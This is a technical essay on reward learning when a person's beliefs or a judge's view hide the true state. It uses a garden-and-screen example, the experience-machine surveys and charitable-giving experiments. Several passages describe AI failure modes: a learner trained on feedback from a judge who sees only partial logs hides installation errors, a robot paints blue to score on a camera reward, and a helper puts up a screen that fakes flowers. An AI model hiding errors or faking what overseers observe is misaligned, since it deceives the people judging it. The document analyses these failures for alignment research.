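The first two people make identical choices, and so do the last two. Moves to G don't help tell them apart, because G is worth 1 to all four. A fully deceived person with the outcome reward acts the same as a person with the observation reward, so even a longer record of their choices would not distinguish them.

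Choices in this garden reveal only the product α(1 − p), which is the chance of being fooled multiplied by how much it matters:

α(1 − p) = log( share of G / share of S ) / log( share of G / share of B ).

Since 1 − p is at most 1, this number is a lower bound on α. If it is 0.5, the person puts at least half the weight on real flowers. If it is 0, an observer learns nothing about α unless they can rule out complete deception.

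The bound assumes that the person trusts G. Suppose instead that they can't tell windows from screens and give each an even chance of being real. A person with the outcome reward then moves to G and S equally often, even though nothing has deceived them. When the person knew the state, this pattern refuted the outcome reward. Their odds of choosing either one over B are now 1.57 rather than 2.46, but an observer who doesn't know λ can attribute the lower odds to a person who likes the view and chooses more erratically.

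### Finding out what the person believes

The simplest remedy is to tell the person about the screen. If they believe it, p drops to 0 and the product becomes α. A deceived person with the outcome reward then goes from choosing S 2.46 times as often as B to choosing them equally often, while the choices of a person with the observation reward don't change. If they only half believe it, their credence changes, but the observer still doesn't know what it is.

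The observer can do without full disclosure if they know how strong a piece of evidence is to the person. Suppose a neighbour unexpectedly praises the flowers, and the person thinks this is L times as likely if the flowers are real. The odds that S is a window rise by a factor of L. Write k₀ for the product α(1 − p) before the remark and k₁ for the product after it. Bayes' rule gives

p = (k₀/k₁ − 1) / (L − 1),

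where p is the credence before the remark, and α is then k₀/(1 − p). Take L = 3. For the person who cares only about the fact and was half convinced, p rises to 0.75, the product halves from 0.5 to 0.25, and the odds of S to B go from 1.57 to 1.96. The person who cares equally about both and knows about the screen ignores the neighbour, and their odds stay at 1.57. The formula correctly gives p = 0.5 for the first person and p = 0 for the second. It fails for anyone whose product was 0 to begin with, because there is no response to measure.

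The observer could try to measure p more directly with a bet, but the result also depends on how much the prize is worth to the person in each state, which is an old problem in economics. Suppose the person is indifferent between getting a packet of seeds if S is a window and getting it if S is a screen. Then p is one half if the seeds are worth the same to them either way, but two thirds if the seeds are worth twice as much when their garden turns out to be bare.

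Someone who maximises expected utility ranks acts by multiplying the probability of each state by the value of what the act gives in that state, then adding the results. Doubling a state's probability relative to the others and halving every value in that state does not change the ranking. Observers usually infer a definite probability from bets by assuming that each prize is worth the same in every state.

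Economists found ways to relax this assumption by adding other data. In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* added the choices a person would make under stipulated probabilities of the states. These hypothetical choices determine the person's values, so their beliefs can then be inferred from their actual choices. In the garden, this means asking what the person would choose if S had a stated chance of being a screen. Drèze considered people who can influence which state comes about, so that their effort to bring about a state shows how much they prefer it.

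### Inverse reinforcement learning with beliefs

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning in POMDPs avoids the problem by assuming that the observer can work out the person's beliefs. Choi and Kim's method is the standard example. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two versions of it, one for an observer who has the person's policy and one for an observer who has only recorded trajectories. Chang and colleagues note that the method assumes the transition and observation probabilities are known. The observer can then compute the person's belief at each step and look for a reward that would make the person's actions sensible given those beliefs.

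In the garden, this means the observer supplies p. If the product is 0.5, an observer who supplies p = 0 concludes that α is 0.5, and one who supplies p = 0.5 concludes that α is 1, though both pairs of values fit the record perfectly.

The person not knowing the state is a different problem from the observer having a poor view. Osa and colleagues discuss the two separately. For the observer's problem, they mention work on forecasting people's activities from noisy images and on learning from demonstrations that are partly hidden from the camera. Better cameras help with that problem, but even a complete film of the garden wouldn't show what the person thinks is behind the screen.

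Chang and colleagues try to infer the hidden dynamics along with the reward. In their model, the person and the observer see the same observations, and neither sees the state. The reward may depend on the observation, the hidden state and the action, so it can represent both the sight and the fact. Their Theorem 6 says that the observer can identify the dynamics and the rewards of all actions but one if they know:

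- the person's initial belief;
- the number of hidden states;
- the discount factor;
- the distribution of the random shocks that make choices vary;
- the reward of one reference action in every state.

The first two are needed only because the state is hidden. The last three are also needed when the state is visible, where Kang calls the reference action the anchor.

The proof first recovers the dynamics from how often each observation follows each history. The dynamics and the initial belief then determine the belief at every later step. Choice frequencies at each belief give the differences in value between actions, and the proof uses the reference action to convert these differences into rewards for beliefs. The reward for a belief is an average of the rewards in the hidden states, weighted by the belief, so comparing enough different beliefs gives the reward in each state.

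According to their Theorem 5, the first stage recovers the dynamics from two periods of data, as long as they are not "rank-1", a degenerate case. The theorem probably needs a further assumption, because a single initial belief gives only one weighted average over the hidden states, and many different dynamics can produce the same average. The proof seems to need records that start from several different beliefs.

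Chang and colleagues' simulation does have such records. It contains 3,000 buses with random initial beliefs, each followed for 100 decisions about whether to replace the engine. Each engine is in good or bad condition, but the manager sees only its mileage. The method recovered the dynamics to within 0.006 and the rewards to within 0.012. When Chang and colleagues fitted a model without hidden states to the same data, they got a single maintenance cost of 1.1, while the true costs were 0.2 for good engines and 1.2 for bad ones. An observer who ignored the manager's uncertainty would therefore also have misjudged the manager's preferences.

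They also applied the method to part of the bus-engine data that economists have studied since the 1980s. Allowing for an engine condition hidden from the manager raised the log-likelihood from −4,495 to −3,819. The estimated maintenance cost per 2,500 miles was about $0.23 a month for engines the manager thought good and $1 for those thought bad. The better fit suggests the manager's beliefs matter in these decisions, although with real data nobody can check the estimated beliefs against the true ones.

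When an observer does not know a person's initial belief, the set of models that fit the data shrinks to the true one as the histories get longer (Theorem 7). In the simulation, eight periods were enough to bring the estimated dynamics within 0.1 of the truth. The proof relies on the initial belief mattering less over time. Two people who start with different beliefs but see the same observations come to agree, because engines change condition and mileage carries information about that condition.

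The screen example violates this assumption because whether S has a window or a screen never changes, and the view is of flowers in either case. Two people who start with different credences therefore keep them forever, and a longer record doesn't reduce the ambiguity. Chang and colleagues also assume that the person applies Bayes' rule to the true dynamics, which excludes anyone who is wrong about how screens and windows work.

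### A judge who sees only the view

Lang and colleagues study the reverse of this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and the system learns a reward from the comparisons. In their model, the judge cares about the state but sees only observations. The observer knows that the judge's reward is over states and wants to find out which reward it is.

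The judge sees a sequence of observations, forms a belief about the sequence of states behind it, and works out the average return under that belief. They then prefer one sequence to another with a probability that depends on the difference between the two averages. Suppose first that the learner knows exactly what the judge believes after each sequence. Theorem 5.2 states what remains ambiguous. Two return functions produce the same comparisons if and only if they differ by a constant and a change that

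- averages to zero under the judge's belief after every possible sequence of observations, and
- comes from some reward on single states.

A version of the garden with single views instead of sequences shows how much this leaves open. Say the judge, on seeing flowers, believes that they are real with probability 0.75 and on a screen with probability 0.25. Comparing the view of flowers with the view of a bare garden reveals only

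0.75 R(G) + 0.25 R(S) − R(B).

This is 0.75 both for a judge with the outcome reward and for a judge who gives 0 to a real garden, 3 to a screen and 0 to a bare garden. With the rate of random choice set to 1, both judges prefer the view of flowers 68 per cent of the time. Lowering R(G) by any amount and raising R(S) by three times as much doesn't change the feedback. Lang and colleagues give an example with the same structure, and they point out that some reward consistent with the feedback ranks the hidden option first even if the judge thinks it is the worst.

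A learner that doesn't account for the judge's limited view makes a different mistake. It assigns the judge's average, 0.75, to both G and S. This inferred reward depends only on what the judge sees, so it is an observation reward, even though the judge has an outcome reward. In Lang and colleagues' software example, with a penalty of 1 for hiding an error, such a learner hides the errors from failed installations unless a judge who sees a log that doesn't mention the installation thinks the probability of a hidden failure is at least 5/6.

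Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner against a simulated judge in four settings. The learner that ignored the judge's limited view never found the best policy, while the one that modelled the judge's beliefs correctly found it in three. In the fourth, some ambiguity remained and the learner still hid errors. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained there too. They also construct a case where knowing the judge's beliefs may not help, because some rewards that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the judge's limited view.

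Changes in the judge's beliefs can sometimes distinguish two states that look alike. In another of their examples, two hidden states produce the same view, but one tends to last longer. After a short wait the judge thinks one state is more likely, and after a longer wait thinks both are equally likely. The feedback then contains two different averages of the same two rewards, which is enough to solve for both rewards. The neighbour's remark also separated α from p by changing the belief by a known amount.

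When no ambiguity remains and the assumed beliefs are close enough to the judge's actual beliefs, the error in the inferred return is at most a constant times the error in the assumed beliefs (Theorem 5.4). This constant can be large if the equations are close to having more than one solution.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that writing down a person's belief over every sequence of states is hardly practical. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace it with a belief about features, which are the things the person cares about. Each observation leads the person to believe that each feature is present to some degree. Their feedback is a weighted sum of those degrees, and the learner has to infer the weights. The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs, taken over all observations, span every combination of features that can occur.

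In the garden example, let the two features be real flowers, with weight α, and the sight of flowers, with weight β. A judge who sees flowers assigns these features probabilities (0.75, 1), and one who sees a bare garden assigns them (0, 0). The judge therefore values the view of flowers at 0.75α + β, which gives the learner one equation for two weights. Now suppose the judge reads a report with the shutters closed and comes to believe with probability 0.9 that the garden is in flower. The probabilities are then (0.9, 0), so the judge values the report at 0.9α. If both weights are 0.5, the judge values the view at 0.875 and the report at 0.45, and the learner can recover both weights from these two values.

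This still requires the numbers 0.75 and 0.9. Lang and Forré weaken the requirement to covering, which means that the learner's model of the judge can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They prove that a covering model without ambiguity can replace the true one, and that a model covers the true one if a linear translation from its features to the judge's agrees with the judge's beliefs. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems. They don't test this proposal experimentally, and anyone using it would have to establish that the translation exists without knowing the judge's features.

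### When the method of choosing is unknown too

A person's choices can fail to match what they want because of a false belief, or for many other reasons, such as impatience, habit and error. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn without assuming anything about how the person chooses. They describe the person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. The observer sees only the policy and looks for pairs of reward and planner that produce it.

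A person's policy always fits too many combinations of planner and reward to identify the reward. Suppose the person always goes to G. They may be a perfect planner who is rewarded for going to G, a planner who always picks the worst option and hates going to G, or a planner who goes to G whatever their reward is. The third planner is compatible with every possible reward, so the policy alone can't rule out any reward.

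Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity doesn't distinguish the true pair from the three contrived ones. Given the policy, each contrived pair can be written as a short program, so it is about as simple as any pair that produces the policy, up to a fixed constant. They conclude that the observer needs some assumption about what counts as a person's preferences, and that this assumption can't be derived from behaviour.

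The credence p belongs to the planner in this scheme. The deceived person with the outcome reward and the person with the observation reward are two planner–reward pairs that give the same policy. This ambiguity is harder to dismiss than the one created by the anti-rational planner, because hardly anyone believes that people carefully work out the best option in order to avoid it, but people quite often mistake pictures for windows, or at least fakes for originals. Assuming that people are Bayesian and soft-optimal rules out the contrived pairs but leaves both pairs in the garden example.

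Assumptions weaker than full rationality can still be useful. In 2019 Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. Learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong one, but the losses from the approximations needed to learn it outweighed the gains. The first assumption would work in the garden if the observer had tasks in which the person's reward was known and only their belief about S was in doubt, such as a wager on S for a prize worth the same in either case.

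Another reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that observers have evidence besides the policy. They know that people usually believe what they see, that a realistic screen tends to fool people, and that people can often say what they think is behind it. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns inference from the policy alone, but the observer can be no more confident in α than in such claims about p.

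### Choosing whether to find out

If people's beliefs make it hard to infer their rewards, an observer can watch whether they seek or avoid information about the garden. Someone who cares about real flowers has a reason to look behind the screen, while someone who cares only about the view has a reason not to.

In a two-day example without discounting, the person sees flowers in S and has credence p that the flowers are real. On the first day, they can look behind the screen, if there is one, and see what is really there for the rest of that day. On the second day, they see flowers whatever they do, and they can plant to make sure the garden really is in flower. Planting subtracts 0.3 from their reward.

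Suppose p = 0.8. A person with the outcome reward wouldn't plant without looking, since planting gains them 0.2 on average and loses them 0.3. If they look, they find a bare garden with probability 0.2 and then gain 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 by planting. Looking is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 to them, and they would sacrifice up to 0.14 of reward to do it. A person with the observation reward never plants. Looking loses them a day's view with probability 0.2, so they would sacrifice up to 0.2 of reward to avoid it.

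If a person has only the outcome reward and plans correctly, accurate information never has negative value to them, because they could ignore it and act as they would have anyway. It has positive value only if it might change what they do. In the public park, the person can't affect the flowers, so if they care only about the park being in flower, they have no reason to seek news of it.

Paying for information does not by itself show that a person has the state reward, because a person with the observation reward will also pay to learn which of two windows has the better view. The useful test is whether the person will pay for news about the garden that makes no difference to any later view.

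People can also avoid news without having an observation reward of the usual kind. Some people enjoy being confident that their garden is in flower. Let p be their credence that it is. If their pleasure is proportional to p, honest news has no effect on it on average, because the expected credence after the news equals the credence before it. If the pleasure rises quickly at first and then levels off, uncertainty is more pleasant than finding out. Someone whose pleasure is the square root of p gets 0.9 at a credence of 0.81, but only 0.81 on average after learning the truth. Someone whose pleasure is p² would rather know. In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001), Caplin and Leahy developed a theory of choice in which such feelings about the future are part of what people value. When the pleasure is not proportional to p, no average of rewards over states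 or single observations can reproduce it, unless the observer counts the belief itself as part of the state.

Even without such feelings, the test depends on p. For a person who cares about both and wouldn't plant without looking, but would plant on finding the garden bare, the value of looking is

(1 − p)(α − 0.3) − (1 − p)(1 − α) = (1 − p)(2α − 1.3).

The first term is the gain from planting when it is needed, and the second is the loss of a day's view. A person who would give up at most 0.06 to look may have α = 0.8 and p = 0.8, or may care only about real flowers and already be 91 per cent sure that they are there. Looking is worth nothing to someone who is already certain, whatever they value.

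In this formula, the sign depends only on α as long as p is less than 1, but for people with stronger doubts it also depends on p. With α = 0.8 and p = 0.2, planting without looking gains 0.64 on average and loses 0.3, so the person would plant anyway. Looking would save them the 0.3 only in the one case in five where the flowers are real, which is worth 0.06 on average, and they would lose 0.16 from the view. They therefore refuse to look, although at p = 0.8 the same person would have given up some reward to do so. An observer who concluded from the refusal that they care only about the view would be wrong, because they care about the garden but doubt that the flowers are real.

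## Human choices that separate the fact from the experience

An observer can keep mistaken beliefs out of the test by telling the person exactly what is real. Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, applies this to a choice about a whole life. The machine stimulates the brain so that someone floating in a tank feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. In a later version, Nozick added that users forget having plugged in. He expected most people to refuse, and took this as an argument against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

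The world part is whether the person really writes the novel and has the friend, and the observation is how their life feels to them. Let α be the weight the person puts on living in reality, and d the extra enjoyment they expect the machine to give them during the rest of their life. They choose reality if α is greater than d. Refusing the machine when d is positive rules out a reward that depends on enjoyment alone. Accepting it shows only that α is less than d, so the person may still care about reality.

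Several researchers have put the choice to survey respondents. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's version and several variations on first-year students. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested two more on American adults recruited online. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed one of the student versions so that both lives were equally enjoyable. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had always lived in a machine and could now leave.

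| Choice | More enjoyable life | Chose the machine | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's version | Machine | 16% | 79 |
| A more detailed version | Machine | 42% | 140 |
| The same, when family and friends have all entered machines of their own | Machine | 68% | 101 |
| Already in the machine; reality is a maximum-security prison | Machine | 87% | 24 |
| Already in the machine; reality is a millionaire's life in Monaco | Reality, presumably | 50% | 24 |
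| On behalf of a stranger who has spent half his life in each | Machine | 55% | about 80 |
| The same, with equally happy lives | Neither | 10% | 81 |

### Refusing a more enjoyable life

The 66 students who refused Nozick's machine cared about more than enjoyment if they accepted the scenario as described. But about a third of them gave reasons that contradicted it, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Someone who expects a malfunction has a negative d and would refuse even if α were zero.

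Others said that they had responsibilities to other people. The encyclopedia treats this as a distortion, because Nozick was asking only about the chooser's own well-being. But it is relevant evidence for an observer who wants to know whether people value facts. Whether someone's children are looked after is part of the world, so a parent who refuses for the children's sake has an outcome reward, even if the parent does not value their own contact with reality.

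Respondents to the 2018 survey were told to ignore the effects on others, and 58 per cent still refused to plug in. When family and friends had already entered machines of their own, only 32 per cent refused. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But in this version, life outside the machine lacks both the real family and the experience of their company, while the machine supplies enhanced copies. Both kinds of reward therefore predict that more people will plug in. To separate them, an experiment would have to keep the experience of company the same and change only whether the company was genuine. The philosopher Shelly Kagan described such a pair of lives in 1994. One businessman has a family and colleagues who love and respect him, while another has the same experiences but everyone around him is pretending for personal gain.

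### People who already live in the machine

Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, explains the refusals better than a concern for reality does. This bias also appears in real choices. In one experiment, students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap at no cost, but only about 10 per cent did. If each student had chosen the item they liked better, about half would have swapped, because chance would have given half of them the wrong one.

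De Brigard's reversed scenarios test for this bias by making the machine the status quo. In the prison version, 13 per cent chose reality, whereas a large majority did so in Nozick's version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the drop to status quo bias, but ordinary dislike of prison could explain most of it. The prison version is the least informative, because staying in the machine shows only that α is too small to make up for life in prison.

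In the Monaco version, half of the students stayed in the machine, although leaving offered them both reality and wealth. Staying in the machine here, like staying out of it in Nozick's version, lets people keep the life they know, including the experience of their friends and family. An observation reward that is higher for familiar company than for luxury or unfamiliar bliss can therefore explain both choices without assuming that people care about reality.

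When De Brigard told respondents only that life outside was nothing like the one they had known, 59 per cent chose to stay. Basil Smith gave a more varied sample from two countries a similar scenario that put more emphasis on having to start again, and 71 per cent chose to stay. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, mentions risk aversion as another possible cause.

Weijers tried to remove attachment to the status quo by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. In an early version of this test, 60 per cent of 124 respondents chose the machine for him, compared with 48 per cent of 93 when he had not been switching between the two. The status quo seems to matter, but it accounts for only about 12 of the roughly 40 percentage points between the results for Nozick's version and the final version about Boris. Weijers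 attributes another 12 points to deciding for someone else and 16 to removing other distractions from the scenario.

In the final version, nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine, yet 45 per cent still chose reality for him. If they accepted the scenario, they must have thought that reality was worth a considerable loss of enjoyment.

### The same experience with different facts

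Rowland points out that the other 55 per cent may also value reality, but less than the enjoyment Boris would lose. To test this, he told respondents that both of Boris's lives would be equally long and happy, which sets d to zero. He also told them that Boris could not continue as before and would not remember his choice. Seventy-three of the 81 respondents chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

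If enjoyment were all that mattered, the two lives would be equally good and respondents should have chosen each about half the time. The chance of 73 or more choosing reality would then be less than one in ten trillion. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study severely flawed, because respondents could not answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland did, however, ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

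A more serious difficulty is that when the lives are equally happy, a person gives up no enjoyment by choosing reality. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only enjoyment matters should therefore choose reality, in case they are wrong. The encyclopedia calls this the freebie problem. Rowland's result is therefore evidence that α is above zero, but not evidence of how large it is.

Weijers's result helps estimate how much weight people put on reality. If the two samples were comparable, at most 10 per cent of people would put no weight on reality, about 45 per cent would put some weight on it but less than on the enjoyment at stake, and 45 per cent would put more. These proportions are rough because Weijers surveyed students and Rowland surveyed online workers. Both also asked what was best for Boris, so they measured opinions about a good life, which may differ from what respondents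 would choose for themselves.

The opposite design keeps the facts the same and changes the experience. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that improves how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. Someone who cares only about enjoyment should take the pill, and someone who cares only about the outside world should be indifferent to it, so neither pure reward explains why nearly half refused. Some of them may want their feelings to suit their circumstances, which, like the reward for seeing real flowers, depends on how the fact and the experience fit together. Others may have worried about side effects.

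### The thought of being deceived

People who refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine may be avoiding the unpleasant thought that their life is about to become a sham. Silverstein argued in 2000 that even the refusal serves the pursuit of pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this too strong as a complete explanation, but accepts that distress about plugging in may influence people's answers, even though Nozick asked readers to disregard it.

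Under this objection, an observation reward can explain everything in the garden that the outcome reward explains. A person who knows about the screen sees flowers in both G and S, but thinks they are real in G and fake in S. If we count this belief as part of the observation, the two states are no longer aliased. An observation reward of 1 for seeing flowers and thinking them real, and 0 for anything else, then equals the outcome reward in all three states. The graph of world parts and observations splits into two pieces again, so no choice among these states can separate the hypotheses. Hiding the truth from the person does not help, because they cannot act on a difference they do not know about.

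The machine has an advantage over the screen because it erases the memory of the choice, so the unpleasant thought is brief even though the deception lasts for the rest of the person's life. Suppose the machine adds 1 unit of enjoyment at every step, starting with the next one. With γ = 0.9 the total discounted gain is 9, so the thought's unpleasantness would have to exceed 9 units to justify refusing. With γ = 0.5 the gain is only 1, and an impatient person might well refuse to avoid the thought, just as some people avoid the dentist even though going would benefit them.

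Asking about Boris does not remove the problem, because although he won't remember the choice, the respondent still has to think about condemning him to an illusion. The respondent gives up nothing of their own either way, so slight discomfort could be enough to decide the answer.

A better design would vary how long people remember their choice while keeping the time in the machine fixed. Suppose someone would give up 10 units of enjoyment to avoid the machine if they remembered the choice for an hour before the machine erased it, but only 7 if they remembered it for half an hour. If the unease builds up in proportion to time, an hour of it accounts for 6 of the 10 units, and the other 4 do not depend on how long the memory lasts. Someone avoiding only the unease would have given up 5 units in the second case. Nobody can erase memories on demand, so for now this would have to be a survey.

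The remaining 4 could still include a jolt of discomfort when choosing, however quickly the person forgets it. If that discomfort always matched how much the person minded the fact, they would make the same choices in every situation as someone who valued the fact itself.

Smith objects to all surveys about the machine, arguing that respondents cannot put themselves in the position of someone who really faces the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that calm respondents may judge the value of the two lives better. That reply is reasonable in a debate about what makes a life good, but an observer who infers rewards from behaviour needs to know what people would actually do.

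### Giving away real money

Experiments on charitable giving show what people do when their choices cost them money. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, paired each of 85 students with a different child whose home had extensive fire damage. Each student received $40 or $46 and decided how much of it to spend on books for the child. A foundation also gave a fixed amount, and nobody else was providing books. The students made this decision for six combinations of their own money and the foundation's gift, and the researchers carried out one of the six decisions, chosen at random.

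The experiment tests a model that the economist James Andreoni proposed in 1989. In this model, a pure altruist cares about the total the child receives, while a warm-glow giver gets satisfaction from their own gift. An impure altruist cares about both.

To tell these motives apart, the experimenters moved $6 from the student to the foundation. Suppose a pure altruist wants the child to have $30 worth of books. This student gives $26 when they have $46 and the foundation gives $4, and $20 when they have $40 and the foundation gives $10. The gift falls by the full $6, which economists call complete crowd-out. A student who cares only about their own gift ignores the foundation's contribution and gives less only because they have less money.

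One such comparison is not enough to identify the motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues describe a giver's preferences as

(1 − A − W) log(money kept) + A log(total spent on books) + W log(own gift),

where A is the weight on the books and W the weight on warm glow. If a gift falls by 80 cents for each dollar moved when the foundation gives $10, A and W could be 0.40 and 0.10, or 0.35 and 0.35, or even 0 and 0.80. A second comparison at a different level of giving narrows this down, much as a second environment can in inverse reinforcement learning. An impure altruist's concern for the books weakens as the child gets more of them, while the satisfaction from giving remains, so crowd-out should fall as the foundation gives more.

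Crowd-out was 97 per cent when the foundation gave $4, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete crowd-out. When the foundation gave $28, it was 82 per cent, which is significantly below 100 per cent. The evidence that crowd-out fell between the two is weaker (p = 0.07). For the group as a whole, the estimated weights were 0.594 on the books and 0.021 on warm glow.

These averages hide large differences between people. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues used each person's six decisions to estimate separate weights for 78 of the students. Thirty-seven cared only about the total, eight cared only about their own gift, and 33 cared about both. Averaging the students' weights therefore gives a mixed reward, although more than half of them cared about only one of the two. Some of these classifications are probably wrong, because each person's two weights were fitted to only six decisions.

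The machine surveys contain only one answer from each person, so they cannot show whether each person has a mixed reward or different people have different rewards. If 42 per cent accept the machine, everyone may be undecided in the same way, or a minority may firmly prefer it. People may also share a reward but face different circumstances. In the 2018 survey, respondents who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more likely to accept. They may care about reality as much as anyone else but have more enjoyment to gain. Weijers warns that he tested many predictors without correcting for their number, so the link with depression is tentative.

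The giving experiment separates concern for the child from satisfaction with one's own gift, but either motive can be about a fact or an experience.

| What the giver values | As a fact | As an experience |
|---|---|---|
| The child's books | The child has them | Thinking of the child with them |
| The giver's own gift | Having helped | Feeling good about having helped |

Crowd-out can distinguish students who care about what the child receives from students who care about their own giving, but it can't distinguish wanting a fact from wanting an experience. The students knew how much the child would receive, so someone who wanted the child to have books and someone who enjoyed thinking about the child having them would give the same amount. Similarly, a student with a strong warm-glow motive may want the good feeling, or may want to have fulfilled what they see as a duty to help.

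Students gave anonymously, but they could give up their anonymity to receive an acknowledgement from the Red Cross. This suggests a test for the right-hand column, because the acknowledgement changes what the giver experiences afterwards without changing the gift or the books. If an experimenter sold the acknowledgement privately, the amount people paid would measure how much they value the confirmation itself. To test for the left-hand column, the experimenter could offer a choice between a larger gift that the donor will later remember as small and a smaller gift that the donor will remember as large. People who choose the larger gift care about more than the memory, although they may also enjoy their generosity while choosing.

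## Using the learned reward where the two disagree

The students who bought books for a child acted directly on their own motives, but a helper that looks after someone else's garden has only what it has learned about that person. If its data came only from the two-state garden, it has learned that α + β = 1 but not how the total divides between the flowers and the sight of them. This gap does harm only when the helper gets an option the person didn't have.

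### A choice the helper cannot undo

Suppose a helper takes over a bare garden and must make a permanent choice between tending it and putting up a screen. Tending produces lasting flowers with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the garden bare forever. The screen always works, and permanently shows flowers in front of bare soil. Both options take the same effort, so we ignore it. We count returns from the day the result appears. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 every day from then on is worth 10.

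| Choice | Outcome reward | Observation reward | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend the garden | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Put up the screen | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Tending has the same value in every column because the view matches the garden whether or not the flowers come up. Putting up the screen for someone with the outcome reward is the worse of the two possible mistakes. It leaves that person 8 worse off, while tending for someone with the observation reward leaves them 2 worse off.

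Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most reward-learning methods, including the most popular ones, pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. In this garden, such a method might return either reward, with no warning that as much as 8 was at stake.

### Why accuracy in the old garden does not carry over

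An observation reward that is nearly right in every recorded state gives nearly the right return to every policy in the old garden, by the error bound proved earlier. This bound does not extend to the new garden. The error in a policy's return is the sum, over states, of the error in each state's reward multiplied by the policy's discounted number of visits to that state. In the two-state garden this number is zero for S, so the learned reward for S can be wrong by any amount without affecting any return. With a permanent screen it is 10, so an error of 1 in R(S) becomes an error of 10 in the return.

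If the new policy visited no state more than three times as often as the old one, the total error could at most triple. Here the total error rises from zero to 10, so no limit of this kind holds, however large the multiple.

Planning makes this worse because the helper looks for options with a high learned reward, so it is more likely to choose ones it has overrated. If the person has the outcome reward, underrating S does no harm, because the helper tends the garden as it would have done anyway. But if the helper overrates S by enough, it puts up the screen.

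Skalse and colleagues remark that no guarantee is possible when two environments have very different reachable states, because the learned reward then depends mostly on the assumptions built into the algorithm. One extra state is enough for this in the garden. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that transfer can fail even when the states are the same and only the probabilities change. Take any true reward R₁, any two sets of transition probabilities τ₁ and τ₂, and any function L that gives each state and action a number. There is then a reward R₂ that

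- has the same average as R₁ for every state and action under τ₁, and
- has the average L(s,a) under τ₂, for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

R₂ fits the old behaviour perfectly, but its values in the new environment can be anything at all.

For example, suppose planting succeeds 80 per cent of the time in the old garden and 50 per cent in the new one, and the person's reward is 1 if the flowers come up and 0 if they don't. A reward of 8 for success and −28 for failure has the same average in the old garden, since 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 28 = 0.8. In the new garden it averages −10, so a helper that had learned it would never plant there, although the true average is 0.5. Other choices of the two rewards would keep the average at 0.8 in the old garden and give any number we like in the new one, because two different probabilities of success give two independent equations for the two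 rewards. The general proof solves the same kind of equations for each state and action.

This theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state, because redistribution does not arise otherwise. An observer who considers only state rewards learns from the two-state garden that R(G) − R(B) = 1, and this remains true however often planting fails. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state therefore protects the helper against changed probabilities, if the assumption is true of the person, but not against a new state. If we instead attach the reward for the screen to the move into S, the theorem covers the garden too, because that move went from probability zero in the old garden to one in the new one.

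### Rewards over what a machine sees

Rewards written by hand have the same problem. Suppose a designer wants a robot to collect all the blue blocks in a room, and rewards it for having blue in its camera image. This may work well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks. But if it has a brush and blue paint, it can get more reward by painting. The reward is the same in both cases, so the designer can't tell whether it is a good one without knowing what the robot can do.

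Better judgement about images would not solve this. Even a wise and patient person who rated every possible camera image would have to give each one a single number, whatever caused it. A black image might come from a dark room or a covered lens, and an image of people in distress might be real or faked. Once the robot can paint, the designer's outcome reward has no twin, so there is no right observation reward to find. Rating the last few images together hardly helps, because a painted wall stays blue for as long as the robot looks at it.

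One reply is to make the reward depend on the whole history of observations, which lets a designer reward more behaviours. For example, a person can prefer a history in which the robot carries blocks to one in which it picks up a brush. But a learner has to infer the reward from histories that people have rated. If no rated history includes a brush, the rewards that fit the ratings will differ on painting, just as the garden's rewards differ on S.

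Another reply is that the reward can depend on the robot's own model of the world, so that the robot gets credit for rooms it believes contain collected blocks, not for images of them. This requires finding the part of the model that represents blocks. Even a slight mistake could be serious, because a robot that searches hard for high-scoring situations may find ones where that part of the model no longer represents blocks.

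### Learning from the person while helping

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine share a single reward that only the person knows, and the machine learns about it from what the person does. The machine treats its observations as evidence about the reward, not as something to maximise, but it might still benefit from a sensor that gives false readings.

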